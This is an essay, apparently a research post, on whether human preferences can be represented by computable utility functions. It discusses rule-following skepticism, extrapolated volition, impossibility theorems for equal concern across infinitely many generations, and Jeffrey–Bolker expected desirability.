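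People sometimes care about endless processes. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to find out whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life could end up with every cell off. In that game, each cell of a grid turns on or off at each step according to how many of its neighbors are on. On a finite board, a program can find out whether every cell ends up off by running the game until a position repeats. On an endless board, no program can determine this for every starting pattern, but the computer scientist can still understand the question with an ordinary brain.

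### How much a finite brain can settle

It is less clear whether a finite brain can settle what someone wants in infinitely many cases. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised the general problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. Kripke imagines a skeptic who suggests that the right answer is 5, given what the person used to mean by "plus". Perhaps they meant "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers fit both. Asking how they would have answered does not help much, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before they die, and people are disposed to make mistakes.

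The same doubt applies to "some day". Only finitely many descriptions of histories are short enough for a person to read. Let N be a day later than the first press in every history they describe in which someone presses the button. Among the histories anyone could read about, the wish that someone press the button on some day and the wish that someone press it within N days are satisfied by the same ones. But a program can evaluate the second wish by reading N days of a history, while no program can evaluate the first. If a person's preferences depend only on how they would judge particular histories, those judgments don't determine which of the two wishes they have. Their preference about very late presses would then be undefined rather than uncomputable.

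A person can also respond to general statements. If told that the first press will come after N days, for some enormous N, they may say that the delay makes no difference, whatever N is. The skeptic will then ask what they mean by "whatever N is", and the question has some force in logic. Take any consistent list of axioms about days, written in first-order logic, the standard language of formal proof. Add a name, c, for a day, and the statements that c is later than day 1, later than day 2, and so on without end. Any finite number of these statements is consistent with the axioms, since c could be a sufficiently late ordinary day. By the compactness theorem, all of them together are then consistent with the axioms too. So the axioms cannot exclude a day after every ordinary day, and a first press on such a day would satisfy "someone presses on some day". Demski similarly writes that an agent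 that wrongly believes it will eventually stop procrastinating can be perfectly coherent, just as it is logically consistent to believe in nonstandard numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number.

But the skeptic's doubt doesn't show that preferences are computable. A person who discounts the future by 1 percent a day also has a preference about infinitely many histories, and their finite brain determines what they want in the ones they could never consider no more than it would if their preference were uncomputable. If finite dispositions can't settle infinitely many cases, nobody has a definite preference about all of them, computable or not.

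Someone who thinks that a sentence has a definite meaning only if a procedure could settle it can take a middle position, and accept that "plus" has a definite meaning but deny that "never" does. A procedure can add any two numbers, but no procedure can confirm that nobody will ever press the button. Constructive mathematicians hold something like this view. People who hold it also cannot assume that every program either halts or runs forever.

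It would also make the button preference computable, but the preference would no longer rank any history above another. If the history in which nobody ever presses the button has no definite value, then every history that does have one is worth 10, so a program that always prints 10 is right wherever there is a right answer.

### Someone who wants Welsh never to die out

A person who wants the Welsh language never to die out would be sorry to learn that it will die out in 2100, in the year 3000, or in a million years.

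The vaguest word in their wish is "Welsh". Languages change gradually, and Latin didn't turn into Italian on any particular day. In the year 10,000, people may speak a descendant of Welsh that no present speaker would understand, and the person may have no view on whether that counts as Welsh. So their preference is probably undefined in many cases, all of them finite and easy to describe.

The vagueness of "Welsh" does not make the wish computable. Suppose we replace the word with any precise definition that lets a program check each day whether anyone still speaks the language. A program can still approach the wish only from above, as long as the last speaker could die arbitrarily late. The vagueness would matter only if it affected the word "never".

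We can also use the question about a civilization that dies after t steps to test what someone means by "never". If a friend offered "not for N years" instead, for some enormous N, some people would accept, and their wish would then be computable. Others would refuse, saying that the speakers alive in year N + 1 would lose as much as today's speakers would. That reason applies equally to any N. Kripke's skeptic could still say that it leaves the meaning of "never" open, but by the standards we use when we say that someone means addition by "plus", a person who gives this reason means never. They have an uncomputable preference, and they didn't need an uncomputable brain to acquire it. How many people would refuse is an empirical question, and most people have probably never thought about it.

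### If the universe is finite

The question of computability may not matter, because the universe can hold only a finite amount of information. Hibbard argues that infinite sets are an unnecessary complication in AI theory, since finite sets are adequate for a finite universe. He relies on the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the observable universe can hold at most 10¹²⁰ bits. This limit grows with the square of the universe's age. In a trillion years the universe will be about 73 times as old, so the limit will be about 5,300 times as large, and Hibbard uses 10¹²⁴ bits as a safe upper bound.

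A universe with 10¹²⁴ bits has at most 2 to the power 10¹²⁴ possible states. If each time step lasts one Planck time, the tiny unit that Hibbard uses, a trillion years contains fewer than 10⁶³ steps. An agent that takes one action and makes one observation at each step then has fewer than 2 to the power 2 × 10¹⁸⁷ possible histories. Because this number is finite, any preference over these histories is computable, as in a world that is sure to end within a year, but the table of their values would be far too large to use. *Incompleteness theorem for physics* (2018) describes the same tradeoff in a different argument, about rival explanations of physical evidence. With only N factors to consider, the problem is computable, but the computer would have to store a list of at least 2ᴺ items.

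The argument here depends mainly on the time limit. The button puzzle needs only two symbols, but its histories are infinite because the days never run out. If a world has finitely many states and follows fixed rules without randomness, it must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever, so a program that knew the rules could determine whether the button is ever pressed. But Hibbard models the world with programs that make random choices, and such a world can return to the same state without doing the same thing next. Lloyd's limit doesn't provide a last day either, because it grows without bound if the universe lasts forever. Hibbard says we could choose a much larger limit, as long as it is finite, but in such a universe Lloyd's formula would eventually exceed any fixed limit. A commenter on *Utilitarianism is irrational or self-undermining* argues that our light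 cone, the region we can affect or be affected by, will always be finite even if the universe never ends, but a region that is finite at every moment can still last forever.

If every history ended, even at an unknown time, the button preference would be computable. A program could read each history to its end and check for a press, although no single time limit would work for all histories. Questions about plans would still be difficult. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a similar point about proofs that an AI system is safe, using a theorem of the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot. A program can check any statement in one finite world of known size, but no program can determine, for every statement, whether it is true in all finite worlds. The proof constructs, for any Turing machine, a statement describing a complete run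 that ends in a halt. Some finite world fits the statement if and only if the machine halts. So a program could judge every completed history of Welsh, but it could not always tell whether a plan would keep the language alive to the end in every finite world where someone might try it.

The usual answer to the finite-universe argument is that people aren't certain of the physics. Someone may give a 1 percent chance to an endless future, and their preferences cover whatever they think might happen. But this answer is weaker if their utility is bounded, because misjudging an unlikely future then causes only a limited error. If all histories are worth between minus 10 and 10, a program that gives every endless history an arbitrary value in that range misjudges an option's expected utility by at most 0.01 × 20, or 0.2. So Hibbard could say that the finite table is a good approximation for anyone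 who thinks an endless future is unlikely, unless they think the stakes are much larger there than in finite futures.

People can also care about infinite things even if the universe is finite. For example, they might ask an AI for proofs about an infinite set, such as the whole numbers, and Hibbard accepts that the AI can look for them just as a human mathematician would.

### Values as the result of reflection

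On another view, a person's values depend on what they would endorse after thinking much longer and knowing much more. This would explain how people can be wrong about their own values. Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". The AI would use detailed knowledge of people's brains to work out what they would come to want. Christiano (2012) tried to state such a goal precisely in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He didn't think it was an adequate way to control AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the utility of a world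 to a person as how good that person would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

If a program can simulate the reflection, it can compute V(w, s), the verdict on a world w after s years of thought, for any w and s. If reflection has no time limit, the person's true value for w is the limit of V(w, s) as s grows. So if the verdicts always converge, the values are limit-computable, though there is no signal when a verdict has stopped changing. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that a program can't simulate the reflection, because human judgment depends on hidden powers of carbon atoms that silicon lacks. In that case, he expects the attempt to simulate it to fail early and harmlessly, when the AI finds that it can't predict people's moral judgments.

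A computable brain may well have uncomputable preferences. Suppose the deliberators approve of a constitution unless its principles, written as formal axioms, contradict one another. They search through all possible proofs one by one, and withdraw their approval if they find a contradiction. A computer could carry out each step of this search. In the limit, they approve of exactly the consistent constitutions. But no program can decide for every list of axioms whether it is consistent, since such a program could also solve the halting problem.

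The deliberators need unlimited paper to reach uncomputable values. Suppose a simulated person has a fixed amount of memory, thinks without any random choices, and receives only a finite description of the world they are judging. They have finitely many possible states, so they must eventually return to an earlier one and then repeat the same thoughts and verdicts forever. A program can run the simulation until a state repeats and check the verdicts in the cycle. If they are all the same, that verdict is the limit, and if they differ, there is no limit. An ordinary brain's reflection therefore leads to computable values, even if it lasts forever. Uncomputable values become possible when the idealization lets people's memories or notes grow without bound, and Yudkowsky's phrase "thought faster" explicitly covers extra neurons.

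The limit may also fail to exist. Yudkowsky calls one such problem "muddle", as when a person would not want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't. He calls another "spread", when what someone would come to want is random or too hard to predict. He also recognizes that different reasonable starting definitions of reflection might lead to different stable results. Someone who reads a persuasive defense of egoism before they have children may end up with different values from someone who reads it afterwards, even if both eventually read everything. In that case, each order of reading has its own limit, and nothing in the person's brain makes one of them correct.

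Groups may find coherence even harder to reach. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that, in the limit, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips, while disagreeing about other things. But the essay *CEV* argues that people differ more in their distant ideals than in their everyday decisions, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". A reply suggests first finding what people now agree on, then extrapolating it.

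Someone might want people to go on making new music forever. No program that reads each history as it unfolds can make guesses that converge, on every history, to the right answer about whether this happens. The same limit applies to deliberators who care about this and whom a program can simulate, so on some histories they will change their minds endlessly or settle on the wrong answer. Someone who sincerely wants this kind of endless recurrence therefore can't also hold that their values are whatever such reflection would converge to.

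Yudkowsky wants a young AI to leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess when reflection is too chaotic. That is a sensible precaution, but the AI would have to rely on an estimate of how chaotic the reflection is. At any finite stage, it can't be sure whether a verdict will change again, even if the verdict has already changed a hundred times or stayed the same for a century.

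Critics of idealized values also ask who chooses the method of reflection. If my idealized self should choose it, we need a method for producing that self, and the same question comes up again. A few extra layers of deliberation make no difference to computability. Suppose one deliberation eventually settles on a method from a numbered list, and a second deliberation should use that method. At stage s, a program can run the second deliberation from the beginning for s years, using whichever method the first currently favors. Once the first has settled, the program always uses the right method, so its verdicts converge to the right values. The same construction works for any finite number of layers. But if every layer needs another to approve it, they may never all have settled, and the values may be undefined.

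### Stopping the deliberation

One way to avoid these problems is to fix a length for the deliberation, such as a thousand years of simulated thought. A program can then run the simulation to the end and output the verdict, so the resulting values are computable.

The deliberators can also read only a limited part of a history. At ten symbols a second without a break, they would read about 3.2 × 10¹¹ symbols in a thousand years. If each symbol stands for one day, that covers about 860 million years. If the first press comes later than that, they reach the same verdict as they would if nobody ever pressed.

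They could avoid this mistake if they were allowed to state their values instead of giving a verdict on each history. The statement "A press on any day is worth 10, however late it comes" takes a few seconds to write and describes an uncomputable utility function. A deadline makes people's values computable only if those values consist of the verdicts they have reached by then.

The thousand-year deadline is also arbitrary, and a more careful choice would not remove the problem. Suppose a program sets a separate deadline for each question and allows more time for harder ones. If the verdicts at those deadlines were right in all but finitely many cases, another program could store the exceptions and compute the limit. So whenever the limit is uncomputable, any such schedule gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many questions. In the earlier example, the deliberators would approve infinitely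 many constitutions whose contradictions they had not yet found.

If a person would want to withdraw a verdict after further deliberation, their values are not simply the verdicts reached at the deadline, and those verdicts are not correct by definition. For example, the deliberators might continue for another year and find a contradiction in a constitution they had approved, and the person might then want to withdraw the approval.

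## Equal concern for infinitely many generations

The person who would not accept "not for N years" in place of "never" refused because Welsh speakers in year N + 1 would lose as much as today's speakers. Many economists and philosophers hold the more general view that when someone lives should not affect how much their welfare counts. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, the mathematician and philosopher Ramsey (1928) asked how much of its income a nation should save if it goes on forever. He refused to discount later enjoyments, calling such discounting "ethically indefensible" and attributing it to a weak imagination.

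Most people would also say that a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. This principle and equal concern for all generations are together enough to rule out a computable utility, and much more.

### Anonymity and Pareto

A stream x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists the welfare of each generation in an endless future. Economists state the two convictions as conditions on how someone ranks streams:

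- Finite anonymity: if rearranging the welfare levels of finitely many generations turns x into y, then x and y are equally good.
- Strong Pareto: if every generation is at least as well off in x as in y, and at least one is better off, then x is better than y.

For a fixed, finite number of generations, total welfare satisfies both conditions, and a program can add it up.

The word "finitely" in the first condition is essential. Suppose every second generation has welfare 1 in stream x, every fourth generation has welfare 1 in stream y, and all the others have 0. Both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so some infinite rearrangement turns one into the other. If all rearrangements preserved value, x and y would be equally good. But x is better by Pareto, since generations 2, 6, 10 and so on are better off in x and no generation is worse off. *Maximal Social Welfare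 Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (Goodman and Lederman, 2024) gives a general version of this argument.

### Why no program can evaluate the preference

Let eₙ be the stream in which generation n has welfare 1 and every other generation has 0. Swapping generations 1 and n turns e₁ into eₙ, so by anonymity all these streams have the same utility, c. The first n − 1 generations of eₙ match the all-zero stream, and a computable utility is continuous, so as n grows, the all-zero stream must also have utility c. But by Pareto its utility must be lower than c, because one generation is better off in eₙ and none is worse off. So no computable utility satisfies both anonymity and Pareto.

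Any computable utility that respects Pareto must therefore assign arbitrarily little value to adding a good life to the all-zero stream, if that life comes in a late enough generation.

A program can't approach such a utility from above either. If it could, a stream that agreed with the all-zero stream for long enough could not be much better than it, yet every eₙ is better by the same amount. A program also can't approach the utility from below, because the streams with a single 0 at place n and 1s everywhere else are all worse than the all-one stream by the same amount, however long they agree with it.

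Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, credits the economist Peter Diamond with a stronger result from 1965. Diamond used a weaker form of continuity, which applies only when two streams are close in every generation at once. The streams eₙ never come close to the all-zero stream in that sense, but the two conditions still conflict with this weaker continuity.

### No utility function at all

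Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no assignment of real numbers to streams satisfies both conditions, so the preference has no utility function, not even an uncomputable one.

A short proof uses only two welfare levels, 0 and 1. Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has welfare 1 if qₙ < r, and 0 otherwise. Let y(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. If a utility function u satisfies Pareto, u(y(r)) is greater than u(x(r)), so there is a gap between the two numbers.

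For any larger real number s, infinitely many generations have welfare 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). If the extra generation in y(r) isn't one of them, swapping it with one that is doesn't change the utility. After any such swap, x(s) is better by Pareto, so u(x(s)) is greater than u(y(r)). The gaps for different values of r therefore never overlap, so each contains a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions, so u cannot exist.

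This rules out limit-computable utilities and everything beyond them. People may lack a utility function because they are undecided. Someone who ranked every pair of streams in line with both conditions would also lack one, but because they would draw more distinctions than the real numbers can represent.

### A complete ranking that nobody can describe

A person could still rank streams without giving them numbers. Svensson (1980), in *Equity Among Generations*, proved that some complete ranking satisfies both conditions. In Zame's sketch of the proof, y beats x if rearranging finitely many generations of y produces a stream that is better than x by Pareto. This leaves many pairs unranked, but a lemma Edward Szpilrajn published in 1930 guarantees that the remaining pairs can be ranked consistently. The lemma depends on the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of nonempty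 sets there is a function that picks one member from each, even if nobody can give a rule for picking.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) describes another construction, which makes the role of the axiom of choice easier to see. It compares the running totals of x and y after each generation. If x is ahead from some point on, x is better. But suppose the generations come in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the good lives fall in the odd-numbered blocks in x and in the even-numbered blocks in y. Then the lead alternates forever. To rank such streams, Lauwers uses a free ultrafilter, which classifies every set of whole numbers as large or small. For any set, either it or its complement is large, but not both. The overlap of two large sets is large, and every finite set is small. The better stream is the one that leads at a large set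 of generations. The axiom of choice implies that free ultrafilters exist but doesn't specify one, so we know that x and y have a ranking without knowing which is better.

Zame shows how strange any such ranking must be. Suppose a fair coin toss sets the welfare of each generation in each of two futures, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. What is the probability that the first future is better?

No such ranking exists. Suppose one did, and that two futures were each generated by tossing a fair coin for every generation. Rearranging finitely many generations never changes which future is better, so by the Hewitt–Savage 0–1 law, the first future is better with probability 0 or 1. The probability can't be 1, because by symmetry the second future would then also be better with probability 1. So it is 0, and the two futures are almost certainly equally good. There must then be a particular future z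 that is exactly as good as almost every future the coins could produce. Turning over the first coin still leaves a series of fair tosses, so the changed future should also be exactly as good as z, with probability 1. But the change helps or harms only one generation, so by Pareto the original and changed futures can't both be as good as z.

This set has no probability, so mathematicians call it non-measurable. Any event that someone can define by alternating "there is a day" with "for every day", however many times, does have a probability, so the ranking lies beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy.

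It also shows that the ranking depends on the axiom of choice. In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which every set of real numbers is measurable, so no such ranking exists there. The model satisfies ZF and a weaker axiom, dependent choice, which Zame says is enough for nearly all of formal economics. In another of Solovay's models, the full axiom of choice holds, but every definable set of real numbers is measurable. Zame concludes that ZFC cannot prove that any particular definable ranking is complete and satisfies both conditions. A definition does work if we add Gödel's axiom of constructibility, which puts all sets in a definable order, because we can then define the ranking as the first suitable one in that order. But many set theorists reject that axiom.

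Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion through one of Ramsey's theorems in logic. Ramsey proved that however one sorts all pairs of whole numbers into two boxes, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in the same box. The same is true of triples, or of groups of any fixed finite size. With the axiom of choice, it fails for infinite groups, because one can sort the infinite sets of whole numbers so that every infinite set has infinite subsets in both boxes. The collection in either box is called a non-Ramsey set.

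To get one from a ranking, Lauwers treats an infinite set of numbers as a list of changeover dates. In future A, the generations between the first and second dates flourish, then those between the third and fourth, and so on. In future B, the generations between the second and third dates flourish, then those between the fourth and fifth, and so on. The set goes in the first box if B is better, and in the second box otherwise. Suppose B is better, and delete the first date. The new A is then the old B, and the new B is the old A except that its first group no longer flourishes, which can't improve it. The new A is therefore better than the new B, so the shortened list goes in the second box. Lauwers finds suitable deletions for the remaining cases too, so every infinite set of dates has subsets in both boxes.

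Adrian Mathias showed in 1977 that Solovay's first model contains no non-Ramsey sets. Lauwers cites the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who compared a nonconstructive existence proof to news that a treasure exists, without its location. Lauwers adds that in this case we also know nobody will ever find the treasure.

In *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets*, Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) asked how much of the axiom of choice these rankings need. They constructed a model that contains both non-measurable and non-Ramsey sets but no complete ranking that satisfies the conditions, so the rankings require more choice than either kind of set does. Lauwers's construction shows that a free ultrafilter is enough, and the existence of free ultrafilters is weaker than the full axiom.

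### Weakening the Pareto condition

Weakening Pareto can't make the preference computable, because anonymity alone is nearly incompatible with computability. Suppose there are finitely many welfare levels, and take a stream in which each occurs infinitely often. For any other stream and any n, finitely many swaps give the first stream the same opening n entries as the other. The swaps don't change its utility, so by continuity the two streams have the same utility. A computable utility that satisfies finite anonymity therefore gives every stream the same value.

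A weaker Pareto condition allows a utility function that is not computable. In *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, Dubey and Laguzzi (October 2026) studied a condition that requires a strict preference only when no generation loses and all but finitely many gain. They proved that a real-valued utility can satisfy this condition and anonymity exactly when every set of possible welfare levels has a lowest or a highest member. This holds for the levels 1, 2, 3, … but not for the fractions between 0 and 1, where every complete ranking that satisfies both conditions is non-constructive.

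| Condition | Who must gain for the future to be better, if nobody loses | Result in combination with finite anonymity |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | At least one generation | No utility function, even with two welfare levels |
| Intermediate Pareto | Infinitely many generations | No complete ranking with an explicit description, even with two welfare levels |
| Almost weak Pareto | All but finitely many generations | A utility function exists if every set of welfare levels has a lowest or highest member, and not otherwise |
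| Weak Pareto | Every generation | The same as for almost weak Pareto |

For the levels 1, 2, 3, …, their utility function gives a higher value to the future with fewer generations at the lowest level. If two futures tie, it compares the number at the second-lowest level, and so on. With only the levels 0 and 1, we can set the utility to 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the number of generations at level 0, and to zero if there are infinitely many. A program can start with an estimate of 1 and halve it each time it reads a 0, so this utility is upper semi-computable.

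Ramsey used a similar method. He assumed a highest attainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss, and asked the nation to minimize its total shortfall from Bliss over all time. This works well for futures whose total shortfall is finite. But the 2⁻ᵏ rule treats a future in which every other generation suffers as no better than one in which every generation does, which hardly anyone who cares about future generations would accept.

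### Discounting

Economists usually give up anonymity. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) started from simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future, including continuity, and showed that they imply impatience, at least for broad classes of futures. If he is right, anyone who wants a continuous utility function has to accept some discounting, so discounting isn't always a failure of imagination.

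Ramsey also analyzed the effects of discounting future welfare. At about three-quarters of 1 percent a year, welfare counts half as much if it comes a century later, and about a thousandth as much after a thousand years. He argued that the rate must be constant if successive generations are to share preferences. If every generation discounted its first fifty years at a higher rate than later years, people in 1928 would compare welfare in 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, while people in 2000 would make the same comparison at the higher rate.

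Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018), in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?*, report that Kenneth Arrow accepted Koopmans's argument, perhaps reluctantly. They suspect that Koopmans meant it to apply to a single consumer, not to someone choosing for society. They instead weight each generation by the probability that it will exist. If the population is steady and the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent every year, the weight on year t is 0.999ᵗ, as it would be with a discount factor of 0.999, but everyone who lives counts equally. This weighting makes expected total welfare finite as long as individual welfare is bounded and the expected number of people who will ever live is finite.

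That last assumption matters most. It holds if humanity is certain to go extinct eventually and the risk of extinction outpaces population growth. But if there is even a 1 percent chance that humanity will never die out, the expected number of people is infinite, and the two conditions conflict again.

### Rankings with gaps

One can also keep both conditions and give up completeness. The best-known ranking of this kind is the overtaking criterion. In Zame's version, x is better than y if, from some generation onward, x's running total stays ahead of y's by at least some fixed margin. This definition is explicit, at the second level of the arithmetical hierarchy, but it does not rank the streams in the example with doubling blocks.

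Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007), in *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that no real-valued utility function preserves even this partial ranking. The argument with the fractions applies here too, because x(s) overtakes y(r), and y(r) overtakes x(r).

Zame proves that any ranking that respects anonymity leaves almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. For instance, if coin tosses decide whether each generation has a good life in each of two futures, the future with more good lives so far will keep switching forever. This result is less serious than it sounds, because Zame draws both streams from the same distribution. If each generation has a 60 percent chance of a good life in one future and a 50 percent chance in the other, the first future overtakes the second with probability 1. Choices that matter are more likely to resemble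 this case than the coin-toss example.

A more serious objection is that overtaking depends on the order of the generations. Suppose the odd-numbered generations flourish in one future and the even-numbered ones in another. In the natural order, neither future overtakes the other. If we list the same generations with two odd numbers before each even one, the first future overtakes the second. Goodman and Lederman think impartial preferences shouldn't depend on the order, so they require the ranking of two futures to stay the same when we rearrange both in the same way, even if we move infinitely many generations.

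Together with strong Pareto, this requirement makes gaps in the ranking unavoidable, as a proof by the philosopher Amanda Askell shows. Swapping the odd-numbered generations with the even-numbered ones turns a future in which only the odd-numbered generations flourish into one in which only the even-numbered ones do, and vice versa. If either future were better, the other would have to be better too, so a complete ranking would have to call them equally good. By the same reasoning, the future in which the odd-numbered generations flourish would be exactly as good as one in which only every fourth generation does. The future in which all the even-numbered generations flourish would then be no better than the one in which only every fourth generation does, which contradicts Pareto. Goodman and Lederman also identify the most complete ranking possible with two welfare levels. In that ranking,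 one future is at least as good as another if only finitely many people are worse off in it and at least as many are better off.

### Whether people hold these views about infinite futures

Ramsey may not have lived by his principle. He seemed to favor the present in an after-dinner talk to the Apostles, a private society in Cambridge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) suggest that he may have changed his mind, or presented a more respectable view in the journal. The economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation, which the *Notes* call entirely convincing, is that the talk expressed Ramsey's personal discount rate, while the paper was about the rate that society should use. If so, people may hold equal concern as a view about public policy but not as a personal preference.

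The infinite horizon is also probably not meant literally. The economist Asheim and several co-authors describe it as a modeling choice that stands for a large number of future people. Someone who wants to treat a large but finite number of generations equally can simply add up their welfare.

The two conditions are still easy to accept in the infinite case, because each applies even to futures that differ in only one or two lives. The existence of infinitely many other people does not seem to make it more acceptable to favor an earlier person over a later one, or to refuse a benefit that harms nobody. Completeness is much harder to believe in. Few people have compared a future in which the odd-numbered generations flourish with one in which the even-numbered ones do, and it would not be surprising if they had no preference. The most plausible version of equal concern is therefore a ranking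 with gaps, which someone can describe exactly but no utility function can represent.

For most decisions, a computable utility can come close to equal concern for all generations. It can give the first N generations equal weight and shrink the weights by a constant factor after that. If welfare is bounded, this utility fully satisfies strong Pareto, but it satisfies anonymity only among the first N generations. For any N, it values a life in generation N + 1 less than one in generation N, which the person who wanted Welsh never to die out refused to accept.

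## Expected utility without a computable utility function

To choose between the few options it has on any given day, an agent needs only an expected utility for each and never has to work out how good an endless history is. Demski builds on this difference in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, arguing that an agent can have coherent expectations about whether anyone will ever press the button, and can revise them daily, even though no program can evaluate the utility function behind them. If he is right, someone who wants Welsh never to die out can act on that wish without replacing it with a computable approximation that gives less weight to speakers in year N + 1.

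### Reductive utility

Demski calls the view he opposes "reductive utility". It has three tenets:

1. An agent's beliefs are about which world is the actual one, where a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe.
2. A utility function from worlds to real numbers represents the agent's preferences.
3. A program can compute this function.

The first tenet assumes that the universe consists of some basic stuff, such as quarks or strings, and that a list of independent facts about this stuff determines everything else. Under the second, nothing outside the world can affect its utility, so there are no further moral facts for the agent to be unsure about. If someone cares about beauty or consciousness, their utility function has to be defined in terms of quarks, so it must contain something like a beauty detector. The third tenet excludes the button preference.

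Demski worried that he was attacking a straw man, but Ben Pace, who reviewed the essay, wrote that he held the view when he first read it and had relied on it when discussing Bayesian reasoning. In a later comment, Demski conceded that he had made the view more extreme than necessary and had set up a false dichotomy to make several points at once. He wanted to show that beliefs and utilities can both be about events instead of worlds. He also thinks uncomputable utilities seem strange mainly to people who start from worlds. For someone who starts from coherent expectations about events, a utility function on worlds is only what would justify those expectations, so it is less surprising if no program can evaluate it.

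One can accept the point about computability without giving up worlds. Most of what follows about the button uses only ordinary probability theory.

### Desirability without complete worlds

The theory that Demski recommends comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who published it in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In the account given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), people believe and desire the same kind of thing, namely propositions, such as "it rains on Saturday" or "someone presses the button on day three". Each proposition has a probability and a desirability. Suppose p₁, …, pₙ are the different ways in which p could be true, and no two of them can be true together. Then

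Des(p) = Des(p₁) × P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ) × P(pₙ | p),

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p. If it rains on Saturday, say, there is a 3/4 chance that we stay at home, which is worth 2, and a 1/4 chance that we go to the beach anyway, which is worth −6. The desirability of rain is then 2 × 3/4 − 6 × 1/4, or 0.

The parts in this formula need not be complete worlds or final outcomes of any kind. We could divide "it rains and we stay at home" again by how hard it rains, and the values of the new parts would have to average to 2. In the reductive view, the values of worlds come first and the values of events follow from them. Jeffrey's formula only requires that the values at different levels of detail agree, so he needs no distinction between desirability and expected desirability.

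Bolker's axioms go further and rule out complete worlds, because they require an atomless set of propositions, one in which every possible proposition divides into more detailed ones. The usual justification is that one can always add how a coin would land if someone tossed it. Bolker proved that a person's preferences over such propositions maximize desirability, relative to some probability function, if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two more conditions. One of these, Averaging, implies that if p and q can't both be true, "p or q" is neither better than both nor worse than both. The other, Impartiality, is a technical condition that lets us compare probabilities by looking at preferences. Jeffrey admitted that he included it because the theorem requires it.

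The theorem allows more than one probability function to fit the same preferences. Suppose Ann gives equal chances to a press at some time and to no press ever, and values them at 10 and −10. Ben gives a press a chance of 3/4, and values a press at 6⅔ and no press at −20. More generally, if Ann's desirability for an event is d, Ben's probability for it is Ann's multiplied by 1 + d/20, and his desirability is d divided by the same factor. This division preserves the order of desirabilities, so Ann and Ben rank all events identically despite their different probabilities. Someone who knew only their preferences could not tell them apart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this ambiguity disappears if preferences are unbounded, or if one adds conditions on which events the person considers more probable.

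Demski doesn't need a unique answer, because Ann and Ben would make the same choices. The theory attracts him because it assumes less about people. He has doubts about human utility functions, but finds it much easier to believe that "humans have expectations on propositions". He thinks something like this could even be true of neurons, though neural expectations would not obey the axioms.

### The button, day by day

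Suppose an agent assigns probability 1/2 to nobody ever pressing the button, and 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ to a first press on day n (1/4 for day one, 1/8 for day two, and so on). The probabilities for all days add up to 1/2, so the expected utility at the start is 0.

If n days pass without a press, two possibilities remain. The probability that nobody ever presses was 1/2, and the probability that the first press comes after day n was 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. The chance of any press is now

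2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ / (1/2 + 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾) = 1/(2ⁿ + 1),

and the expected utility is 20/(2ⁿ + 1) − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance that someone will still press | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These numbers satisfy Jeffrey's formula. On day one there is a 1/4 chance of a press, after which the value is 10, and a 3/4 chance of no press, after which it is −10/3. The weighted average is 2.5 − 2.5 = 0, which equals the initial value. The whole table can be computed with basic arithmetic, although no program can evaluate the utility function that the values come from.

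The numbers fit an agent who is watching someone else decide whether to press the button. If the agent controls the button, pressing today is worth 10 and waiting is worth −3.3, so it presses at once, as Demski notes. But then it was wrong to give itself only a 1/4 chance of pressing on day one. The difficulty arises because Jeffrey treats acts as propositions like any others, so an agent assigns probabilities to its own choices. Demski offers the example only to show how an agent can coherently update a discontinuous preference, not to solve the harder problem of an agent that has to predict itself.

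### When expectations converge to the truth

In this example, the expected utility approaches the true value on every history. It jumps to 10 at the first press and stays there, or sinks towards −10 if no press ever comes. The "upward" form of Paul Lévy's zero–one law gives a similar guarantee for any probability distribution over histories and any bounded, measurable utility. Measurability excludes only very strange utilities, such as those that depend on sets with no defined probability. As the agent reads more of the history, its expected utility converges to the true utility with probability 1, even if the utility is uncomputable.

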